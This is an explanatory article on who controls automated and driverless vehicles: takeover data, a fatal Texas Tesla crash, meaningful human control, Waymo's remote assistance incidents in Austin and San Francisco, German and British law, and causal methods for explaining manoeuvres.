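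In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, so both briefly influenced the car. In these cases, a log that records only when the system disengaged would place the driver's first action too late.

Wang and Zhou then looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

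The most dangerous moment often comes when the log already records the person as in control, so a safety record that counted only crashes with the system engaged would miss some of the risk that built up while it was driving. This doesn't show that taking over made matters worse, because the researchers selected cases in which the gap was already closing, and the time to collision was likely to fall further whoever was driving. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s is three seconds from a collision, and a second later it is two seconds away unless somebody has braked. The figures may differ for ordinary drivers, since people who install openpilot are probably unusually interested in the technology.

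### Losing attention over time

The Delft experiment can't show how attention fades on a long drive, because the takeover request came only 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), which also had participants take over nine times, used the same timing. Short sessions let researchers collect many takeovers from each person, but after a minute in the seat, a person still expects something to happen.

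Older research suggests that long sessions would give worse results. In a 1948 experiment by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. Attention can also decline over weeks, as drivers come to trust a system. In a small road trial that IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2020, drivers using a Volvo's steering assistance were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. These signs included using a phone and taking both hands off the wheel.

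Better software may make drivers less attentive. A driver who has to correct the car twice a year, rather than every ten minutes, has almost no reason to keep watching.

### An override in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, where through traffic has to turn right. It went straight on and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The speed limit was 30 mph. According to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026), the driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was engaged. *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* (The Next Web) reports that he also told police he had passed out.

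The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published on 15 July, gives preliminary findings on a crash in which the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The driver's statement is compatible with the data, because the feature could have been on while the pedal controlled the car's speed.

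Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports that the acceleration disabled the feature. The NTSB page doesn't say so, and overriding the speed doesn't necessarily turn off the automated steering. Investigators have yet to report whether the person or the software was steering. By the end of the street, who was steering may have made little difference, because a turn with a radius of 10 metres at 70 mph requires a sideways acceleration about ten times that of gravity, and ordinary tyres can provide only about a tenth of that.

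The pedal data show that the driver's foot on the accelerator set the car's speed, but not why it was there. He may have pressed the pedal deliberately, mistaken it for the brake, or lost consciousness. The Next Web reports that his phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which are evidence of his opinion of the software, not of what he intended that evening. The same article says the NTSB found that the driver caused the crash, but the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. Police arrested him in July on a manslaughter charge, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). The victim's family has sued him and Tesla, using an argument like the one that led to a $243 million verdict over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida.

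According to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, Tesla requires a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel. If the driver had passed out, the car was giving final authority to someone unable to use it. A designer could limit that authority. The UN's rules for automated lane keeping, which don't apply to this car, let a system reduce or suppress a driver's input if it is about to cause a collision. But software sometimes detects obstacles that aren't there, and a driver may need full power to get out of danger. That is a good argument for letting drivers override the software on a motorway, but a much weaker one when the car is heading towards a house at twice the speed limit.

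### Meaningful human control

A driver can press a pedal, and so physically control the car, without having decided to. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a theory that separates physical control from what they call meaningful human control. The term came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a machine might kill someone unlawfully and nobody could fairly be held responsible. The two philosophers proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which they also applied to automated vehicles.

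The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. If there is a good reason to slow down, the car should slow down, and without that reason it should behave differently. The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

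A driver can have a hand on the wheel and meet neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition. Suppose she rests it there to keep the alarm from sounding while she reads her messages, and the car passes a school at closing time at exactly the speed limit. Children on the pavement are a good reason to go slower, but the software responds only to the limit and the driver hasn't seen the children, so the tracking condition isn't met. She also believes that the car slows down near schools by itself and that the manufacturer would be to blame if it hit someone, so she doesn't meet the tracing condition either.

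An engineer at the manufacturer might meet the condition instead, by knowing how the feature behaves near schools and accepting responsibility for that. But if the engineers and the supervising driver each think the other is answerable, nobody meets it. On this theory, a car with no one at the wheel could be under more meaningful control than hers.

Critics can fairly ask whose reasons count, since the theory requires the car to track the *relevant* reasons and somebody has to work out which those are. If the driver in Katy pressed the pedal on purpose, the car responded to his wish to go faster, but not to the speed limit or to the safety of the people in the house.

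### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry. Their fields included motion planning, safety, law, ethics and psychology. The experts first explained what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted the answers into thirteen categories of reasons at four levels:

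- **normative:** moral principles and social norms, such as avoiding harm
- **strategic:** longer-term aims, such as a short journey
- **tactical:** dealings with other road users, such as overtaking or giving way
- **operational:** moment-to-moment steering and braking

They also linked the reasons to the people who hold them. A passenger may want to arrive on time, for example, while a cyclist wants enough room.

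The experts then watched a video in which an automated vehicle is taking a passenger to an important meeting. It will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if it keeps its speed, but it comes up behind a cyclist going half as fast. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and the vehicle detects no safe place to pass. If it stays behind the cyclist all the way, the journey will take 40 minutes.

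The experts consistently put safety first. They were more flexible about traffic law, and their views on efficiency, comfort and public acceptance depended on the situation. Suryana and colleagues used these findings to derive a framework that puts safety first but lets a car break a traffic rule, within limits, when strict obedience would defeat more important values. A car might therefore be justified in crossing the double line to give the cyclist more room when the road is visibly clear, but not in crossing it before a blind bend to get a passenger to a meeting.

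This resembles a rulebook with safety at the top and priorities below it that change with the context. That kind of rulebook also best fitted people's judgements in the ScenicRules comparison. Interviews can reveal reasons that engineers have overlooked, but interviews with 18 volunteers can't establish how much weight each reason deserves. The researchers approached 35 people, starting with their own professional contacts, and did not interview anyone specifically as a cyclist or passenger.

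### Measuring whether a car responds to reasons

The main practical objection to the tracking condition is that it is hard to test. A car that slows down outside a school may be responding to the children or to a speed bump, and a single recording can't show which. A tester could remove the children and keep the bump to see whether the car still slows down, but such tests cover only the reasons that somebody has thought to list.

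One way around this is to build the list into the software. In his doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) translates reasons into a form that software can use. A supervisory layer scores possible trajectories by how well they serve each person's reasons and balances the scores between people. This makes tracking measurable, but a designer has to choose the scoring functions and how to balance the scores.

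In the dissertation, Suryana also tries to assess control in practice, using a driving-simulator experiment and interview data from users of Tesla's driver assistance. In the simulator, Suryana compared participants' sense of control with measurements of driving behaviour. The measurements captured some aspects of tracking during particular events.

Wang and Zhou's road data suggest another measure, though they weren't testing the theory. They fitted a model to how people braked after 822 takeovers, then used it to simulate one second of human driving, starting from moments when the assistance was still following another car. The model relies on looming, the closing speed relative to the remaining gap. When the real car's approach produced more looming than the simulated human's, the system was more likely to disengage soon afterwards. Drivers seem to take over when the car isn't responding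 to a closing gap as they would. This is a fairly objective sign of failed tracking, but it covers only one of the driver's reasons and nobody else's.

Tracing is harder to measure. Suryana found that it can't be inferred from behaviour alone, because two drivers can brake at the same moment even if only one understands the system or feels responsible for it. Researchers have to ask drivers about both. One proposition published with the dissertation is that human operators will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, a manufacturer that makes supervised driving feel safe also weakens the driver's sense of responsibility.

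## Who is in control when remote staff assist a driverless vehicle

A driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat to override it, but the company operating it usually has remote staff who can influence what it does. How much control they have depends first on whether they drive the car (remote driving) or advise it while it drives itself (remote assistance).

### Driving and advising from a distance

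Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, compares its remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. If an assistant suggests how to deal with an unusual road closure, the truck acts on the suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

Delay is much more dangerous in remote driving than in remote assistance. A car travelling at 35 mph covers nearly 5 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver whose video arrives that late is reacting to the view from that far back. A remote assistant may take several seconds to respond to a request anyway, so another tenth of a second on the connection makes little difference, provided the car keeps monitoring the road in the meantime.

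Some tools are hard to classify. Tesla's staff can take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, if the car is moving at no more than 2 mph and its software grants them access. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This is remote driving, though slow and rare. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it reaches the shoulder. This seems closer to driving than to advice, though as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

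### How a request works

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo's letter in reply gives the fullest account of an ordinary request. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of agents, sometimes even when it could continue without help. Software assigns the question to an agent with the right certification. The tasks range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. The car stays in control of the driving while the agent looks at the scene and replies, which takes seconds on average. The car then uses or rejects the reply, and the agent returns to the pool.

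In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. According to the NTSB, an agent called the emergency services after the Santa Monica collision and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

The car issues all the driving commands, can overrule the agent and determines when to request help. Because Waymo's agents don't watch particular cars, they can't correct a car that makes a mistake but doesn't request help. The cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix had not recognised the signs, so presumably nothing triggered a request.

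According to Waymo's letter *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about every 43 vehicles, far too few for constant supervision, which supports Waymo's account. Waymo also says the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an agent answers.

Waymo has not always volunteered this information. Peña's *Written Testimony* (2026) to the Senate commerce committee described nearly 200 million miles "without a human behind the wheel" and did not mention remote assistance. At the hearing, Peña told senators that some agents work in the Philippines, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). About half of the agents work there, according to the letter.

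### What seven companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) presents the findings of Senator Edward J. Markey's staff. They are the work of one senator's office, which wants federal regulation, although School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* attributes them to a Senate investigation. The table combines the office's figures with information from the companies' letters.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay |
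|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres or approve the vehicle's proposals | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another | Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or, as a last resort, drive | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
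| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | United States | At worst 333 ms |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious danger, partly because a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. But the office acknowledges that no research has established how long a delay must be to make remote assistance dangerous. Its objection that Waymo's overseas agents need only a Philippine driving licence is more relevant, since people who interpret traffic situations on American roads should know American rules. Waymo says it trains them in those rules and reserves the more complex, urgent tasks for staff in the United States.

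No company would disclose how often its staff intervene. Waymo argues that the number of requests its cars send to staff is not material, because the cars resolve most of them alone. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, and Waymo withheld that as a trade secret. That proportion, combined with the number of sessions per mile, would be a much better measure of how far the cars depend on people than the number of requests.

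Motional came closest to an answer. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its vehicles have become better at getting round obstacles, but it doesn't show that the total number of remote interactions has fallen.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's side of the road, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind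 followed, and there was no crash.

Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. It has not determined why the agent answered wrongly. The agent was in Michigan, so staffing abroad can't explain the error. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause unless the delay was far longer than usual, because a bus keeps its signals on for many seconds.

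The wording of the question may have contributed. A "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car had no way to tell which the agent meant. Waymo measures its agents on both handling time and correctness, which gives them a reason to answer quickly. It is not known whether the wording or the time measure affected this answer.

Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said only that its system "can" reject a suggestion. That is still true after Austin, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the authority to reject advice is much less useful when the advice is a fact than when it is a path. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as the car that waited for the cyclist did. It is much harder for a car to check a factual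 answer that it requested because its system was uncertain.

The car could still weigh the remote agent's answer against its own evidence. Suppose that in each of 1,000 similar scenes the software estimates a 90% chance that a school bus has its signals on, and that this estimate is accurate. The signals are then on in 900 scenes and off in 100. An agent who errs once in 100 answers would wrongly say "No" in 9 of the 900 scenes and rightly say "No" in 99 of the other 100. Of these 108 "No" answers, 9 would be wrong, or one in 12, which is far too many to justify driving past a bus that may be loading children. If the estimate had been 50%, and also accurate, one "No" in 100 would be wrong.

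A second agent's opinion would greatly reduce the risk if the two agents' errors were independent, but both might misread the same poor image. Waiting would also reduce the risk, and a bus rarely stays for long. Waymo hasn't published its software's confidence level or how much weight the software gave the answer.

The update that followed the school-bus recall made waiting for the bus a higher priority than clearing the way for it. This change might not have helped, because a rule about buses with active signals has no effect once the software accepts that no such bus is present.

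The phrase "advice, not control" accurately describes the steering in Austin but understates the agent's influence. The car issued every command, but it apparently based its choice on the agent's answer. Meaningful human control would also depend on whether the agent understood that answering "No" would send the car past the bus.

### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request for confirmation first. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the blackout caused a spike in requests, and some cars waited in the street for answers.

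The county transportation authority reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled (SFCTA, 2026), and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that they were stuck for two minutes or more. That would be half of Waymo's national fleet, so the figure may count some cars more than once. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

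Waits grow quickly once requests exceed capacity. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 130 requests arrive each minute, most cars get a prompt answer. If 200 arrive, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes behind 600 others. The stopped cars also block other cars, which may then send requests of their own.

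Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety specialist, called the jams an "operational management failure" and did not blame the cars' software. Koopman is right about the backlog, but the software contributed by requesting confirmation so often. Waymo had adopted the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, but they place a heavy load on remote staff when hundreds of cars request them at the same time.

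Waymo's main technical remedy was a software update that gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". The company also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but at a city hearing in March it would not disclose its ratio of agents to vehicles or when its capacity would increase. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, has since submitted an inquiry about another traffic breakdown, on 4 July, according to KQED.

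If a car won't move until its remote staff answer, they have a veto in practice, even if the car is formally free to continue. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, argues that this affects the system's classification. If the car drives on safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits, it belongs at Level 4. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, Level 3 is arguably more accurate. Smith has campaigned for SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition, which would make it harder to describe a stop in the middle of a junction as a safe outcome.

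### Germany's two-way arrangement

Under German law, a driverless vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law proposes a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. The supervisor must be a human being rather than a company, according to JD Supra's *German Federal Council Clears the Way*. The vehicle must send the supervisor enough data to assess the proposal.

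The supervisor can also prescribe a manoeuvre. The vehicle must check it and, if it would endanger people, must not carry it out and must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Simmons & Simmons' *New German draft law on autonomous driving* describes this check in the draft of the 2021 act. The supervisor can deactivate the driving function at any time (Library of Congress, 2021). Under the draft, the vehicle itself plans and carries out all the steering (Rödl & Partner). The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no remote driving" among the act's principles. Since December 2025, however, Germany has allowed trials of remote driving under a separate regulation.

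Either the remote supervisor or the vehicle itself can trigger a stop, but both must approve a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane beside a solid line, for example, the vehicle stops and proposes to cross the line. The supervisor judges whether the obstruction justifies breaking the rule, and the vehicle checks whether the oncoming lane is clear when it sets off, because each has better information for its own decision.

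This arrangement would not necessarily have prevented the Austin incident. Once a vehicle's software registers that a bus has no active signals, it no longer treats passing the bus as a violation, so it does not request approval. It might have helped if the car had requested approval to pass a stopped school bus instead of asking about the signals, because the agent would then have had to consider what the car was about to do. Motional's vehicles already send a proposed plan with their requests.

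It also would not have prevented the San Francisco jams. Stopping is a sensible default when a single vehicle's system cannot determine how to proceed, but a few hundred vehicles stopping at once can block a city's ambulances. Requiring vehicles to stop out of the way would help where there is room.

### Britain's licensed operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mostly specifies who must organise the exchange between remote staff and the vehicle. A self-driving car without a user-in-charge will need a licensed operator, typically a company, to oversee its journey. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. A separate role, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car drives, though one company may hold both roles.

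The Act does not specify whether the car's decision or the staff's should prevail when the two conflict. But a car doesn't count as travelling autonomously if somebody is monitoring it with a view to stepping in at once, so an operator can't satisfy its duty by having someone supervise every drive as a safety driver would. The operator needs other ways to detect problems, such as alerts from the car and calls from the police.

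Britain's duty to respond to problems would seem to cover the San Francisco backlog well, because an operator that can't answer its cars or the emergency services is not responding. Germany's rules are more precise about a single disputed manoeuvre. The strictness of the British duty will depend on licensing regulations that the government has not yet made.

### Who should have the last word

The vehicle is better placed than the remote agent to judge whether a path is clear, because its sensor data are current, while the agent sees a slightly old picture and takes seconds to reply. The vehicle's ability to refuse an agent's instructions also protects people from a tired agent or a hacker. Aurora designs its trucks not to accept remote steering or braking from anyone, so an intruder who got into the assistance system could send only suggestions.

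A person has the better claim to control when the difficulty is interpreting the scene. People are usually better at recognising an odd road closure or a police officer's gesture, and they can understand why breaking a rule might be justified. A vehicle that can always refuse instructions can also get stuck. Smith calls this the "I'm sorry, Dave" question, after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses an astronaut's order, and suggests that the cars in San Francisco may have rejected all of the agents' recommendations. Waymo's explanation was the backlog, which makes this less likely to be the main cause. But Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car, and firefighters then have to do it.

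It therefore seems wrong to always give the final decision to the vehicle or always to the staff. The vehicle should be able to refuse a path that its sensors show to be dangerous, whoever suggests it. When staff tell it that an apparent hazard isn't there, it should accept a single answer only if its own evidence is weak or a mistake would do little harm. Otherwise it should wait, as it should beside a school bus.

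When a stopped driverless car is blocking an ambulance, waiting is dangerous, and a remote agent may be unreachable or unable to help. Someone at the scene should then have final control, and California requires a manual override for emergency crews for this purpose. San Francisco's officials reasonably object that moving robotaxis is not the city's job, so companies still need enough staff nearby that emergency crews rarely have to move a car themselves.

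## How to find what caused a manoeuvre

Suppose an automated car stops behind a vehicle that has broken down at a red light. Nobody intervened, so it is clear who was in control, but less clear what caused the stop. The usual way to find a cause is to ask a counterfactual question about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Under the but-for test, one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first.

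The car would still have stopped for the broken-down vehicle if the light had been green, and for the light if the vehicle had been absent. Neither the red light nor the vehicle passes the test, which oddly implies that nothing caused the stop.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

An actual cause is something that brought about one particular event, as opposed to a general tendency such as red lights making cars stop. In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause that handles overlapping causes. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

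The analyst lists the relevant variables and writes an equation for each one that depends on others. Three will do here, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *R*: the light is red
- *V*: a stationary vehicle is ahead
- *S*: the car stops

The equation *S* = max(*R*, *V*) means that the car stops if either *R* or *V* is 1. Events outside the model, such as the signal's timer and the breakdown, set both to 1.

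In the 2015 version, a candidate is an actual cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The candidate and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the candidate would have prevented the outcome, if necessary with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

The red light alone fails the second condition, because if *R* becomes 0, *V* is still 1 and the car still stops. The vehicle alone fails for the same reason. If both become 0, *S* also becomes 0, so the pair meets the second condition. The pair also meets the third, because neither half meets the second condition alone. The red light and the vehicle together are therefore the actual cause, and each is part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this version.

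The two earlier versions let the analyst imagine that the vehicle was absent, although it was there, and ask whether the light would then have mattered. It would have, so they count the light as a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning they count the vehicle as one too.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses the 2001 version to measure how close the outcome came to depending on each cause. A candidate's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that candidate. The stop would depend on the light if the vehicle were absent, so *k* is 1 and the light's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The vehicle's is also 1/2. If a pedestrian had been crossing in front of the car as well, each of the three would have had 1/3. A but-for cause needs no other change, so its degree of responsibility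 is 1.

These numbers need not add up to 1. If a car would have skidded only with both an icy road and too much speed, the ice and the speed each have a degree of 1. The measure also doesn't account for intentions, so it isn't a measure of moral or legal blame.

### How the choice of variables changes the answer

If the vehicle ahead was instead waiting for the light, the model needs another equation, *V* = *R*, because the vehicle would have driven off on green. Changing the light now changes everything else in the model, so the light becomes a but-for cause. The vehicle is no longer an actual cause under the 2015 version, because removing it would have left the car facing a red light.

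Or suppose the vehicle did break down, some way short of the stop line, and the car's software braked for it before it needed to brake for the light. The analyst can add two variables, one for braking for the vehicle and one for braking for the light. The second is 1 only if the light is red and the car isn't already braking for the vehicle, so here it was 0. If the analyst holds it at 0 and removes the vehicle, the car doesn't brake, so the vehicle was the actual cause and the light was only a backup.

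| What the analyst assumes | Actual cause (2015 version) | Light's responsibility | Vehicle's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle has broken down | Light and vehicle together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The vehicle is waiting for the light | Light | 1 | 1/2 |
| The vehicle has broken down and the car brakes for it first | Vehicle | 0 | 1/2 or 1 |

The last figure depends on which scenarios the analyst allows. It is 1 if they allow one in which the vehicle is gone, the light is red and the car doesn't brake for the light. If they reject that scenario because it contradicts how the car works, they must also change the light to green, and the figure is 1/2. In the middle row, the vehicle has some responsibility without being an actual cause because the two columns use different versions of the definition.

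The first and last rows predict the same behaviour for every combination of light and vehicle, so tests that change the light or remove the vehicle cannot tell them apart. An analyst would need a record of what the software was braking for. A modular planner can keep one, but a learned policy may not handle the vehicle and the light in separate steps.

Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations* that the choice of variables is ultimately subjective. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) warns that people can abuse this choice, for example by leaving out an inconvenient variable, since nothing the analyst holds fixed can be identified as a cause. Waymo's analysis of the Santa Monica collision held the approach speed fixed, so it could not have identified the speed as a cause.

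### Which obstacles caused a crash

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to crashes of simulated cars. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses LiteRacer, a simulator in which a neural network uses lidar to steer a car along a track with obstacles. After a crash, the researchers looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce it with all the others removed. They call this a sufficient explanation.

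They kept the shape of the track fixed and considered only obstacles that the car had sensed. They also required the car to hit the same obstacle as before, because otherwise a set of obstacles that produced a different crash would have counted as an explanation of this one.

The simplest algorithm tries every combination of obstacles. Each additional obstacle doubles the number of simulation runs, from 64 with six obstacles to 1,024 with ten. A faster algorithm first removes obstacles at random a few hundred times and uses the results to estimate each one's degree of responsibility. It then adds obstacles to an empty track, starting with the most responsible, until the crash recurs. Finally, it checks whether a smaller set of those obstacles also produces the crash.

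Elimelech and colleagues tested both algorithms on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians, and the faster algorithm used 200 random trials.

| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Runs, every combination | Runs, guided by responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

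The guided search found equally small explanations, but it saved effort only when there were 12 or more obstacles. Skipping the last step cut the total to about 205 runs but produced explanations of 5 to 7.5 obstacles, more than twice as many as necessary.

An engineer who knows how to reproduce a crash may still not know how to prevent it. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026), a car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 has the same effect, much as the broken-down vehicle has the same effect as the red light. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so Yaacov and colleagues call those two obstacles a necessary explanation.

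A guided search for necessary explanations was tested on 1,500 crashes in the simulators LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles each. The search couldn't remove the obstacle that the car hit, since that would trivially prevent the crash. It needed 5% to 78% fewer runs than an exhaustive search, depending on the setting.

They then used the explanations to alter each scene slightly so that the crash didn't recur. With 400 runs per crash, this always worked in LiteRacer, but so did moving obstacles at random. In MetaDrive no method always worked, but theirs succeeded most often and usually made the smallest changes. Most searches took between 7 and 20 minutes, about as long as random search.

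Under their definition, a set of obstacles counts as a necessary explanation even if removing it makes the car hit something else. The analysis also considered only obstacles as possible causes, and they never moved, so it could not have found fault with the neural network. The method could be used more widely, however. Waymo could rerun a school-bus incident from the autumn of 2025 with the software from before its August release. If the old version waited for the bus and the new one drove off, the release would be a but-for cause of that violation.

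### Removing an object from the picture

When a model drives from camera images, an analyst can edit an object out of an image, run the model again and measure how far the planned path moves. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do They See?* with Alpamayo 1, the NVIDIA vision-language-action model described earlier as Alpamayo-R1. They took 210 street scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and used an image generator to remove one object at a time and fill in a plausible background, which gave them 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. For each image they averaged several of the model's sampled paths, then calculated the mean distance between the two averaged paths in each pair.

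Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a truck by 0.51, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Traffic lights are small in the image, so their rank suggests that the model has learned to give them weight. Red lights moved the path by 0.76 metres and green ones by 0.23, although the researchers could identify the colour of only 119 of 531 lights.

Results for single scenes were much less convincing. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with different random seeds, only 40% of the objects that had ranked among a scene's top three stayed there, and about 6% of all objects kept their exact rank. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49% of cases. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model processes the scene as a whole, but random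 variation would produce roughly the same figure. The model was also at a disadvantage because its only camera input was a single still image from the front.

Even a perfectly stable version of the test would miss overlapping causes. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car waiting to turn left while two others approach. Removing either approaching car changes nothing, because the turning car still has to wait for the other. The paper's method therefore starts with an empty road and adds each object on its own. Either approaching car then makes the turning car wait, so both count as relevant.

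They applied this to Autoware, the open-source driving system. Adding a vehicle that was about to turn across the car's path shifted the planned path by 6.1 metres on average. Adding one that stopped to give way did not shift it at all, even though human annotators of an earlier dataset had labelled a vehicle in that position as important. This suggests that people's judgements of which vehicles are important are a poor guide to which ones change the planned path.

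Adding objects one at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose a car waits behind a broken-down lorry because traffic is coming the other way. If the oncoming traffic were added to an empty road, the test would miss its effect, because without the lorry the car would have no reason to leave its lane. Removing the traffic from the full scene would reveal the effect. An analyst should run both tests, and ideally remove pairs of objects as well.

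### Attention as a displayed reason

Companies and researchers sometimes explain a manoeuvre with a picture that highlights what the network was "attending" to. The picture is based on attention weights, which are numbers inside many modern networks that determine how much information from each part of the input the network mixes into its output. These weights are very easy to extract, but they don't establish what caused the manoeuvre, because a network can mix in information about an object without that information changing where the car goes.

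Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compared the attention a planner gave to objects with the effect of removing them, in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. The planner, PlanT 2.0, receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so the researchers could delete one cleanly. Reordering the list alone changed the plan slightly. To exclude such noise, they counted an object as relevant only if deleting it changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average.

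The table shows results for the attention method that found the most relevant objects. The first two columns of figures come from its most inclusive setting and the last column from its most selective, so the method could not achieve both sets of results at once.

| Road | Share found, one relevant object | Share found, two relevant objects | Chance that a single flagged object was relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
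| Straight, one lane each way | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
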